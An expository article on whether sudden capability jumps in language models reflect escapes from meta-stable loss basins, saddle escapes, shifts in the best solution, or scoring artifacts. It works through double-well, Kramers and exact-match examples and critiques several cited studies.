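# Sudden capability jumps in language models as moves between meta-stable basins

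## What a basin, a meta-stable state and a capability jump are

A capability jump is a rise in a language model's performance on one skill that is steep relative to the change in size, data or training that produced it. Small and somewhat larger models may both fail nearly every problem of some kind, while a model of the next size solves many. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Jumps also happen within a single training run. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and only much later, fairly abruptly, gets unseen examples right.

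One explanation for capability jumps comes from physics, where a system can stay for a long time in a state that is not its best and then move quickly to another. On this view, a model that lacks a skill is in such a state until something moves it out. The idea is appealing but easy to apply too broadly, so its terms need careful definition.

### How training works

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions to many billions of adjustable numbers. "Model size" usually means the number of weights. Text passes through a stack of layers, and each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

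Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token of real text, and the loss measures how badly it did: it is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Each training step then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

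$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In practice the slope is estimated from a small random batch of text, which makes the path noisy. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. During training, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

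### A marble on a track with two hollows

A marble on a track covered in thick oil can illustrate these terms. The track has a shallow hollow and a deep one. The oil keeps the marble from overshooting, so it rolls slowly downhill and stops at the bottom of a hollow. Each bottom is an attractor, a state towards which the system moves from nearby starting points. An attractor's basin is the set of all positions from which the marble ends up there. A hump separates the two hollows, and the barrier is the hump's height above the bottom where the marble now rests.

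A marble in the shallow hollow is in a meta-stable state because a lower place exists, but a small push will not get it there. If someone shakes the track, a rare run of kicks in the right direction eventually carries the marble over the barrier. The average wait grows roughly as $e^{\Delta U/D}$, where $\Delta U$ is the height of the barrier and $D$ is the strength of the shaking. For a barrier of 0.25, that factor is about 64 when $D$ is 0.06 and about 4,200 when $D$ is 0.03. The crossing itself is quick, so a record of the marble's position shows a long flat stretch and then a jump. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) simulated 400 such particles at each of several noise levels and used their waiting times to estimate the barrier at 0.23, close to the true value of 0.25.

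Tilting the track changes the depths of its hollows. The tilt is a control parameter, a quantity that someone sets from outside. If the track has height $(q^2-1)^2/4 - hq$ at position $q$, with tilt $h$, the two hollows are equally deep at $h=0$. A small positive tilt makes the left one meta-stable. At $h = 2/(3\sqrt{3})$, about 0.385, which physicists call the spinodal point, the left hollow and its barrier disappear, and the marble rolls away without a push.

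Usage varies on whether a meta-stable state needs a barrier. Farid's glossary describes a metastable state as one that holds trajectories for a very long time without being an attractor, and his examples include plateaus, stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. Training can also slow at a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but falls in some direction, even though there is no barrier to cross. On a loss curve, passing slowly through a saddle can look the same as escaping over a barrier. Below, "meta-stable" therefore describes only states that take a push or a rare fluctuation to leave.

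### Three places where researchers speak of basins

Farid's paper reviews about 200 others and adds some laptop-sized experiments. It distinguishes three processes and measures time separately for each. In the first, hidden states change from layer to layer while the weights stay fixed. The second is training, which changes the weights. The third is generation, in which the model picks a token, appends it to the text and processes the whole text again, without changing the weights.

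For each clock, Farid goes through fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics and marks the correspondence as proved, measured or conjectured. "Proved" means proved for a mathematical model of the system, which is usually much simpler than a working language model. "Measured" means that someone has observed the behaviour in trained networks. These are the entries closest to the subject of capability jumps:

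| Concept | Across layers | During training | During generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin of attraction | Regions of input that belong to one class: measured | Step size and batch size affect which minimum a run reaches: measured | Prompts that do or do not fall into loops: conjectured |
| Metastability (Farid's broad sense) | Clusters of tokens that last exponentially long: proved | Plateaus: proved; a slow phase of pretraining: measured | Long coherent stretches before the text drifts: conjectured |
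| Escape through noise | No study found | Escape from minima: proved | Escape from repetition loops: proved and measured |
| Phase transition | No study found | Grokking: proved and measured; induction heads: measured | Repetitive text at low randomness, incoherent text at high: measured |

(An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.)

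The basin reading depends most on the training entry for escape, which has less support than it appears to. Theorists have derived several laws for how batch noise carries a training run out of a minimum. In one, the escape rate depends exponentially on the barrier, and in another it follows a power of a ratio of losses. Farid notes that nobody has measured which law holds during language model pretraining, the stage in which a model trains on a large body of text.

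Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, describe a basin in a model's layers. They feed a model 1,000 nearly empty prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", and average the hidden states at each layer. They call a ball around that average a "hallucination basin". States inside it should stay inside through the later layers and give the same output whatever the prompt was. Under their trapping theorem, a state that enters the ball cannot leave it within a block of layers if every layer in that block shrinks the distance to the centre by some factor below one. Whether real layers shrink distances this way must be measured, and their results depend heavily on the task. Questions with a single factual answer can show fairly clear separation, while summaries and common misconceptions often overlap.

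An attractor describes a system's long-run behaviour, but a forward pass ends after between six and about a hundred layers, so the term may not fit here. Farid warns that the concept needs a finite-time version in this setting. By contrast, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, call the dynamical framing "exact, not a metaphor". They taught Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 36 layers, the codes of 1,600 invented entities, then followed its hidden states on 60 queries about entities it had never seen. In 31 cases the state settled in the region of a memorised code, and in the other 29 it wandered. The capture is real, but "exact" seems too strong. Each of the 36 layers applies a different map, so no single map repeats often enough to define a fixed point, and the captured trajectories run over generated tokens, not layers.

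The remaining sense comes from conversations between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, sometimes against copies of themselves. They converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of one model started in a shared region and drifted towards an area typical of that model. The pattern was the same when the models had neutral roles instead of arguing as supporter and opponent, and selected debates repeated with three seeds ended in comparable places. Ko and Geiping also cite a report by Anthropic on conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of these conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude into what the company called a "spiritual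 bliss" state.

Ko and Geiping use the term "attractor-like basins" as an analogy, and their caution is justified. Their main score divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. All eight models score above one, from 1.50 to 4.08, which they take as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two clouds of points includes the spread of both, so the score would exceed one even without separation. Two identical clouds would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The repeated runs and the distances between cluster centres are better evidence of separation.

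Basins in hidden states or conversations cannot by themselves explain a skill that appears during training, because the weights do not change in either case. From here on, "basin" refers to a basin in the space of weights. This can mean either the set of starting points that lead to one attractor or a region of trained weights with nearly equal performance. The second meaning is the usual one in searches for a barrier between two finished models.

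### Only a training run moves

Each training step moves the weights from one point to another nearby, so we can ask whether the path between two checkpoints crossed a barrier. Researchers can't watch billions of weights directly, so they follow an order parameter, a measured quantity that indicates which state the system is in, such as how strongly an attention head copies the previous token.

No training path connects a model with one billion weights to a model with ten billion. The larger model has nine billion more coordinates and its own loss landscape, and its developers trained it separately from its own random start. Size is therefore a control parameter, and a plot of benchmark scores against size compares the end points of separate runs. It is wrong to say that a model "crossed into another basin as it grew", because no single model grew from one size to the other.

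Data is also a control parameter. When a researcher changes the mixing ratio, the share of the training text that comes from one source, the space of weights stays the same but the loss over it changes shape. This is much closer to tilting the track than a change of size is, and the researcher can even do it in the middle of a run and see how the same weights respond. But most curves over mixing ratios again consist of separate runs.

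Different training histories can produce the same steep curve of performance against model size. In a hypothetical example, a small model needs 200,000 steps to acquire a skill and a large one needs 50,000. If every run stops at 100,000 steps, the small model fails and the large one succeeds, although the small model only needed more time. Alternatively, both models might be able to acquire the skill by chance within the allotted steps, but with a single run at each size, only the large one happened to do so. Both histories are compatible with a meta-stable state, though the first could also be an ordinary slow plateau. If the small model instead lacks the capacity for the skill, it is not in a meta-stable state, because it is already in the best state it can reach. We cannot tell which of these happened from the results at the end of training alone.

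### A strong claim on three models

Marín (2025) goes further in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, claiming to have proved that language models are non-ergodic and that their abilities emerge through discrete transitions. In an ergodic system, following one copy for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many copies at once. The marble in its shallow hollow fails that condition on any timescale shorter than the time it usually takes to escape, so it is reasonable to link non-ergodicity to basins.

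His equation comes from Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist who studies how existing things combine into new ones:

$$N' = N + \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k \binom{N}{k}$$

$N$ is the number of elements now and $N'$ the number one step later. The binomial term counts the ways to combine $k$ elements, and $a_k$, between 0 and 1, limits how many of these are feasible. Marín bases these limits on architectural, training and contextual constraints. If every $a_k$ is 1, three elements become ten after one step and 1,033 after two. This abrupt growth comes from counting combinations. The equation contains no barrier and no competing state in which a system could get stuck.

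The experiments are weaker still. Marín compared three open models of similar size, gpt2-xl, opt-1.3B and pythia-1.4B (1.3 to 1.5 billion weights), and did not compare checkpoints. He tested them on high-school mathematics questions, which he split into easy, medium and hard by their order in the file, with 90 questions per level. Each on its best level, gpt2-xl scored 0.200 and opt-1.3B scored 0.089, both below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options.

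The correlations Marín reports between the constraints include 1.0, 0.5, −0.866 and −1.0. These look like rank correlations over only three points, one for each difficulty level (a tie produces the 0.866). Three items have only six possible orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal occurs by chance one time in three, yet Marín reports a p-value of 0.000 for the perfect correlations.

Marín also finds a "critical threshold" for each model, where performance shifts as the product of the three constraints rises. In his plot, performance runs from about 1.7 to 2.4, so it cannot be accuracy. Its scale matches a score that he computes as a weighted sum of the same three constraints plus a term for their interaction. If performance is that score, both axes of the plot are computed from the same three constraints.

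To test path dependence, he shuffled the answer options of 30 questions and compared each model's solutions before and after. The solutions differed in length and number of steps. However, he sampled the text at random, so two attempts at the same question would also differ. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so this result is about generation, not training.

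## What a move between basins predicts, and what else makes a sudden jump

To test whether a jump was a move between basins, we need to know what results such a move would produce and what results other causes would produce. We start with the marble on its tilted track because we can find its waiting times with a short calculation.

### The tilted double well, with numbers

Leaving out a constant, the height of the track at position $x$ with tilt $h$ is

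$$V(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2} - hx$$

The marble starts at the bottom of the left well and moves according to

$$dx = -V'(x)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW$$

The first term is the pull of the slope. In the second, $dW$ stands for small random kicks that average to zero, and $D$ is their strength.

The slope $V'(x) = x^3 - x - h$ is zero at the bottom of each well and at the top of the hump between them. As the tilt $h$ grows, the bottom of the left well and the top of the hump move towards each other. They meet where the curvature $V''(x) = 3x^2 - 1$ is zero, at $x = -1/\sqrt{3}$. Setting the slope to zero there gives the spinodal tilt, $h = 2/(3\sqrt{3})$, about 0.385.

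For smaller tilts, the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the average wait in 1940. In the form given by Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, it is

$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(a)\,|V''(b)|}}\; e^{[V(b)-V(a)]/D}$$

where $a$ is the bottom of the well and $b$ the top of the hump. The difference $V(b)-V(a)$ is the barrier. The curvatures matter much less, since they only enter through the factor in front.

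Suppose that $D = 0.025$ and that every run stops after 1,000 time units, as a training run stops after a fixed number of steps.

| Tilt | Bottom of left well | Top of hump | Barrier | Mean wait | Runs that cross within 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 | about 98,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | −0.101 | 0.158 | about 2,700 | 31% |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 0.082 | about 150 | over 99% |

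The last column is $1 - e^{-1000/T}$. It relies on a theorem, which Berglund cites, that for weak noise the chance of waiting longer than $s$ times the mean is $e^{-s}$. A marble that has gone a long time without crossing is no more likely to cross soon than one that has just started, so crossing times vary widely. At a tilt of 0.1, a tenth of the runs cross within 284 units and another tenth still haven't crossed after 6,200.

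Kramers' formula is exact only in the limit of weak noise. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) treats it as approximate when the noise is about a fifth of the barrier, and at a tilt of 0.2 the noise is nearly a third of the barrier. Berglund also gives an exact double integral for the mean wait in one dimension. At the same tilt, the integral gives about 175 units for a trip from the bottom of one well to the bottom of the other, while Kramers' formula gives 154. For the two higher barriers, the formula is only about 5% too low. These differences don't change the last column much.

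So a smooth change in tilt produces an abrupt change in outcome. The three tilts are evenly spaced and nothing special happens to the track at any of them, yet runs go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. The chance of crossing passes 10% at a tilt of about 0.06, 50% at 0.12 and 90% at 0.16. Someone who ran each tilt once would see failure, failure and success about two times in three, and might well conclude that there is a sharp threshold between 0.1 and 0.2.

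That threshold depends on how long the runs last. On the same track, about 10% of runs lasting 10,000 units would cross at a tilt of 0, and 98% would cross at a tilt of 0.1. A critical data mixture that researchers find at one training length may therefore change when they train for longer.

The threshold is also far below the spinodal point, so there is little warning before the marble crosses. Close to the spinodal point, the left well becomes very flat and the marble returns slowly after a small push. But at a tilt of 0.12, where half the runs cross, the curvature at the bottom of the well has only fallen from 2 to about 1.6, so an observer timing the marble's return would notice hardly any change.

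Hysteresis is easiest to see without shaking. As the tilt slowly rises, the marble jumps to the right well at +0.385. When the tilt is then lowered, the marble stays in the right well until −0.385. At tilts between these two values, the marble's position depends on where it has been. Shaking narrows the gap between the two jumps, and a slower sweep narrows it further, because both give the marble more chances to cross early.

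### Gradient noise is not thermal noise

Kramers' formula assumes kicks of the same strength everywhere and in every direction, as from the molecules of a warm liquid. The kicks in training come from the random choice of examples in each batch. Farid gives the usual approximation:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}\,C(\theta)}\;dW$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a batch, $\eta$ is the step size and $C(\theta)$ describes how much the slopes of single examples differ from one another. The ratio $\eta/B$ acts as a temperature. But $C$ varies with the weights and with direction, so the effective temperature does too. The height of the barrier then no longer determines how long the wait is. For general dynamics, Berglund replaces the height with a quasipotential, which measures the least push from noise needed to leave the well, given how the system moves.

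A simple case shows how much can change. Suppose that the noise strength at each point is proportional to the loss there, $D(x) = cL(x)$. Each small rise on the way up now counts in proportion to the local noise, and the sum of $L'/(cL)$ along the way is a logarithm. The exponential factor becomes

$$e^{\Delta L/D} \;\longrightarrow\; \left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right)^{1/c}$$

With $c = 0.1$, a climb from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by 1,024, while a climb of the same height from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies it by 2.6. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports a result of this kind for training with random batches, with the logarithm of the loss in place of the loss itself. If that holds for language models, predicting a wait requires knowing the loss at the bottom of the basin as well as the barrier's height.

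Training also differs from the shaken track when the loss is rescaled. If the shaking stays fixed, doubling all heights on the track squares the exponential factor. In training, doubling the loss also doubles the slope of each example's loss, so the noise grows together with the barrier. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that these effects cancel in the continuous-time theory, leaving the escape rate unchanged. Its own theory, which accounts for the finite step size, predicts that the escape rate from a sharp minimum rises with the scale of the loss, and this fits its simulations better.

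The noise also makes a network more likely to settle in some minima than others. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes how a network escapes sharp minima faster than flat ones of equal depth. In a model with one sharp and one flat minimum, *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the noise favours the flat one more strongly than thermal equilibrium would. So a network can leave a basin for reasons that have little to do with a lower loss elsewhere.

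Developers also usually lower the step size during a run, which amounts to cooling the system. At a tilt of 0.2, halving $D$ raises the marble's mean wait from about 150 to about 4,050 units. A model that has not learned a skill before the cooling may have little chance of learning it afterwards, even though its loss landscape is unchanged.

For these reasons, Kramers' formula is a poor tool for calculating how long a language model should take to jump. Waiting times are memoryless more generally, whenever a system settles into its basin much faster than it leaves and conditions stay roughly constant. So the distribution of waiting times across many seeds is a better test than any formula for their mean.

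### Slow escape from a saddle

The simplest example of a long wait without a barrier is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)$$

Here $x$ is the strength of a skill, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). If $x$ is exactly 0 it stays there, but any positive value grows toward 1. From a starting value $x_0$, the time to reach one half is $\ln\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}$. This is 4.6 units for $x_0 = 0.01$ and 13.8 for $x_0 = 0.000001$, so making the starting value ten thousand times smaller only triples the time. With the smaller starting value, $x$ stays below 0.1 until time 11.6 and passes 0.9 by about time 16, which looks like a flat line followed by a jump on a plot with linear axes.

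Real training produces this equation in at least one setting. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks without nonlinearities, in which the output is just a product of weight matrices. Consider one feature of the data that passes through two layers, with weights $a$ and $b$. The network needs $ab$ to match the feature's strength $s$. The push on $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the push on $b$ is proportional to $a$. When both are tiny neither gets much of a push, and when both have grown they speed each other up. For equal weights the product $u = ab$ follows

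$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the step size. After rescaling, this is the equation above. The time a feature takes is inversely proportional to its strength, so a network learns strong features first and weak ones later, with a plateau before each.

Their landscape contains saddles but no local minimum apart from the global one, so training cannot get trapped in a suboptimal minimum. Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 input patterns organised as a tree. It approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights. It also approximated those of a nonlinear network, though they warn that this match probably depends on the task.

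In deeper networks, the wait before escape can grow much faster than logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first escape takes when $r$ of the layers start with small weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others start at normal size. Roughly, each small weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the $r-1$ others, so $da/dt \propto a^{r-1}$. With two small layers, this is exponential growth and the wait is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With three or more, the wait is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the wait 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times as long with three and 100 times as long with four. Because small initial weights alone can produce a very long plateau, such a plateau is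 not evidence of a barrier.

Rawal and DeWeese also found an exception to the staircase picture. When a network with a single output learns a target made of several features, the features all leave the first saddle together, in proportions fixed in advance. So a sudden jump on several skills at once is compatible with saddle escape.

An unstable point differs most clearly from a barrier in how noise affects the wait. In *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line*, Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai (2018) studied a system that starts almost exactly on an unstable point and receives kicks of size $\varepsilon$. Its typical exit time is $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which small deviations grow. For $\lambda = 1$, halving $D$ (which makes the kicks about 30% smaller) adds only 0.35 time units, whereas the same change multiplies the marble's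 wait by 26 at a tilt of 0.2. The chance of waiting at least twice the typical time also shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while for a barrier the chance of waiting at least twice the mean stays at 13.5%, however weak the noise is.

Saddle escape can still produce two groups of runs. Kicks in opposite directions may send runs down opposite sides of the saddle, towards different solutions. A deadline in the middle of the exit times will also separate runs that have left the saddle from those that haven't. If the deadline is the only cause of the split, a modest extension will give nearly all the late runs time to leave.

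A plateau can occur even without a saddle. At a tilt of 0.386, just above the spinodal point, the left well is gone, but the slope where it used to be is so slight that the marble, without any noise, takes about 75 time units to get past. Physicists call this place a ghost. Farid reports that researchers have traced abrupt learning in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to such a ghost.

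It is less certain how far this carries over to language models. A series of such escapes is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) points out that the results for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, assume a simplified form of attention and starting weights close to zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to practice by studying several ordinary attention heads learning together, though on an artificial task in which some earlier positions matter more than others. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof that covers a whole training run as an open problem. Saddle escape and escape over a barrier are both well understood in the settings the mathematics covers, and are plausible guesses elsewhere.

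### A change in which solution is best

The tilted track can produce a jump without any trapping if the marble has enough time. The right well is deeper at every positive tilt and the left well at every negative tilt. After a very long run, the marble's position no longer depends on where it started. With $D = 0.025$, it is then in the right well about 2% of the time at a tilt of −0.05 and about 98% of the time at +0.05. This step is as steep as the earlier one, which was at a tilt of 0.12, where the wait becomes shorter than the budget. The new step is at zero, where the deeper well changes from left to right, and it stays there in longer runs.

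Physicists call this a first-order transition, since the best state switches from one place to another without passing through the places in between. In a second-order transition, the new state grows continuously out of the old one. A standard example is the energy $\frac{a q^2}{2} + \frac{q^4}{4}$, which is lowest at $q = 0$ when $a$ is positive and at $q = \pm\sqrt{-a}$ when $a$ is negative. The lowest point moves without a gap or a barrier to cross, but it moves steeply at first. When $a$ is −0.0001, the positive solution for $q$ is already 0.01, a hundred times the size of $a$. Such a curve is easy to mistake for a jump if it is measured at only a few widely spaced values of $a$.

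Both kinds occur in a small network that Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed. It has no nonlinearities, and its training loss includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ on large weights. For a feature of strength $s$ that the network has learned with strength $\lambda$, in $n$ layers of weights, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}(\lambda - s)^2 + \frac{n\beta}{2}\,\lambda^{2/n}$$

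With two layers, the best $\lambda$ is $s - \beta$, or zero if the penalty $\beta$ exceeds $s$. Lowering the penalty therefore brings the feature in gradually, a second-order transition. A third layer makes the transition abrupt. For $s = 0.8$, a second solution, which includes the feature, appears when $\beta$ falls below 0.351, a spinodal point. It becomes the better solution only below 0.295, where the best $\lambda$ jumps from 0 to 0.4. The solution without the feature remains a local minimum for every positive $\beta$, so a network without noise that starts there would never leave.

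Whether a network gets stuck depends on its history. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer network with 170 weights on data with two features. From a random start, it learned both within about 10 epochs (passes through the training examples). When they started it from a checkpoint that they had trained under a stronger penalty and that had only one feature, the second feature took about 5,500 epochs to appear, and then came abruptly. The data and the penalty were the same both times, so a change in the best solution cannot explain the difference. But the random start shows that a trap can exist without ordinary training falling into it, and language models also start from random weights.

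Ersoy and Wiesner's explanation of the wait is less secure. They averaged 50 seeds at each of five step sizes and found that the logarithm of the wait rose linearly with $B/\eta$, as Kramers' formula predicts. The slope implies a barrier of 0.15, but they calculated 0.003 from the loss. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in the space of weights. In Kramers' formula, though, those directions only change the factor in front of the exponential, which shifts the line without changing its slope. At their stated penalty of 0.32, their loss formula gives a barrier of about 0.028 rather than 0.003, which is still only about a fifth of the barrier implied by the slope.

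A penalty of 0.32 is also a problem because it is above 0.295, so the network would have escaped from the better solution to the worse one. The caption for the same experiment gives the penalty as 0.03, which would remove this problem. The network clearly stayed in one solution for a long time before jumping, but it is not yet clear that the barrier described in the paper caused the delay.

The best solution for a language model can change with its size or data. A smaller model may do better to ignore a rare pattern and use its capacity for common ones, while a larger model may have room for both. In that case, more training time, more noise or a different seed would not help the smaller model.

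### A scoring rule that makes a step

The remaining possibility is that the model improved gradually and the jump comes from how researchers measured the skill. A benchmark score depends on the model's probabilities, and a small change in them can change the score a lot. If an answer counts only when every part is right, the chances of getting each part right multiply, so the score can stay near zero while each part improves steadily, then rise quickly.

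If this explanation is right, a finer measure applied to the same saved answers or checkpoints should show the improvement well before the score moves. Changing the scoring rule should also move the jump, without any new training. No amount of extra training time or noise would make the old and new models two competing states, because each model in between is only a little better than the one before.

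In the steep part of the curve, small differences between runs with different seeds become large differences in score, so a wide spread alone is not enough to show two basins. If the steepness alone causes the spread, the runs will still form one continuous group on the finer measure. That measure has to be specific to the skill in question, because the average loss over a whole body of text covers thousands of skills, and a real switch in one of them may be too small to see.

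Gradual changes inside the network can also add up to a sudden jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), in controlled experiments many attention heads gradually became better at the copying that induction heads do. The sharp change came from the total of their contributions, which were mostly additive. In such a case the model's behaviour does change quickly, and a different score would not remove the jump, but no single head has switched from one state to another.

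### What each explanation predicts

The table describes each explanation separately, but real jumps can combine them. For example, a model may leave a saddle while an all-or-nothing score makes the exit look more sudden. "Barrier" here means a rise in loss along the easiest path between the old solution and the new one, with data and training settings held fixed.

| | Escape over a barrier | Escape from a saddle | Change of best solution, no trapping | Scoring rule |
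|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over seeds | Two groups near the threshold, those that crossed and those that did not | Crossing times close together if the starting weights are of similar size; two groups if a deadline or different exits divide the runs | Small, except very close to the switch | One continuous group on a finer measure, even if scores differ widely |
| Waiting times | Roughly exponential, about as variable as their mean is long; very sensitive to noise | Clustered around a typical value; sensitive to the size of the starting weights, only slightly to noise | No wait beyond ordinary training; longer runs do not move the threshold | No wait; the date of the jump depends on the rule |
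| Hysteresis | Yes, less with slower sweeps or more noise | None that lasts; a fast sweep can show a lag | None | None |
| Barrier between solutions | Yes | No, the loss falls all the way | None in a second-order transition; in a first-order one, low enough to cross quickly | None |
| Early signs | Few if noise causes the crossing well before the spinodal point; slower recovery from small pushes close to it | Steady growth of the order parameter, easiest to see on a logarithmic scale | The losses of the two solutions approach each other, or a new state grows from zero | Steady improvement on a finer measure |

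## Checking that the scoring did not create the jump

The scoring rule is the easiest explanation in the table above to test, because researchers can rescore old answers without training a new model. The dispute over this test began with models that are now several years old, but the test's arithmetic applies to any benchmark.

### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In its plots, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. The paper measures scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

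One of their cases is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, scored close to zero until the 13-billion model, which took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. Google's LaMDA family needed 68 billion weights for the same test, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion weights and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The next smaller PaLM has 62 billion weights, so the rise could have come anywhere between these two sizes, which differ nearly ninefold. On 14 other tasks,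 the smaller PaLM beat chance where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and a different way of encoding digits may explain this.

Many of these tasks come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Its creators proposed a number for how abruptly a score rises, which they called "breakthroughness". In the form that Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) give in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, it is

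$$B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

Here $y_i$ are the scores in order of model size, and $I(y)$ is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes before the lowest. If four models score 1%, 2%, 4% and 54%, the range is 53 points and the median step is 2 points, so $B$ is 53/2 = 26.5. Scores of 1%, 19%, 36% and 54% have the same range but a median step of 18 points, so $B$ is only about 3.

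The measure is very sensitive to how flat the curve is before the rise. With scores of 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 54%, $B$ climbs to about 530, although the jump is practically the same size. If the first three models score zero, which easily happens on a short test, the formula divides by zero. Breakthroughness is useful for finding candidates in a large collection of curves, but it does not identify what caused a jump.

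### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the scores. Their argument starts from the per-token loss, which they suppose falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as a power law in the number of weights $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

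Since the loss is $-\ln p$, the probability of getting one token right is $p = e^{-L(N)}$, which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that the benchmark gives a point only if all $k$ tokens of the answer are right. If every token has the same chance, independently of the others, the expected score is $p^k$. A count of the wrong tokens would instead give about $k(1-p)$, which changes in proportion to the error rate. For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

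| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points of exact match, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and adds almost 80 points.

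The choice of horizontal axis also affects how sudden the jump looks. Suppose that the per-token loss is 0.4 at one billion weights and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The exact-match score is then 0.03% at 100 million weights, 2% at one billion, 14% at ten billion, 37% at 100 billion and 61% at a trillion. On a logarithmic axis, these sizes are equally spaced, and the curve stays nearly flat at first before it rises. On a linear axis that ends at a trillion, the 100-billion model is only a tenth of the way across, so the curve rises steeply at the left edge and then levels off, with no visible flat stretch. A logarithmic axis is reasonable because developers usually multiply the size of their models from one to the next, but a jump that looks sudden on it can span a tenfold increase in size.

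A small test set can hide the early, gradual part of an improvement. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, but it should get about ten right on 10,000. Logical arguments, one of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, has just 32 questions, so each question changes the score by about three percentage points.

There is a limit to how much of a jump this arithmetic can explain. In the power-law example, a longer answer moves the rise to larger models but does not make it any steeper on a logarithmic axis, because multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as moving along the curve. For exact match to go from 5% to 80% within a tenfold increase in size, the total loss on the answer has to fall from 3.0 to 0.22, by a factor of more than 13. Overall training loss falls far more slowly than that. So even if exact match exaggerates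 a jump, something may still need explaining about why the loss on this particular task fell so fast. (The calculation assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If it always picks the likeliest token, a digit flips from wrong to right when it overtakes its nearest rival, which can add some steepness.)

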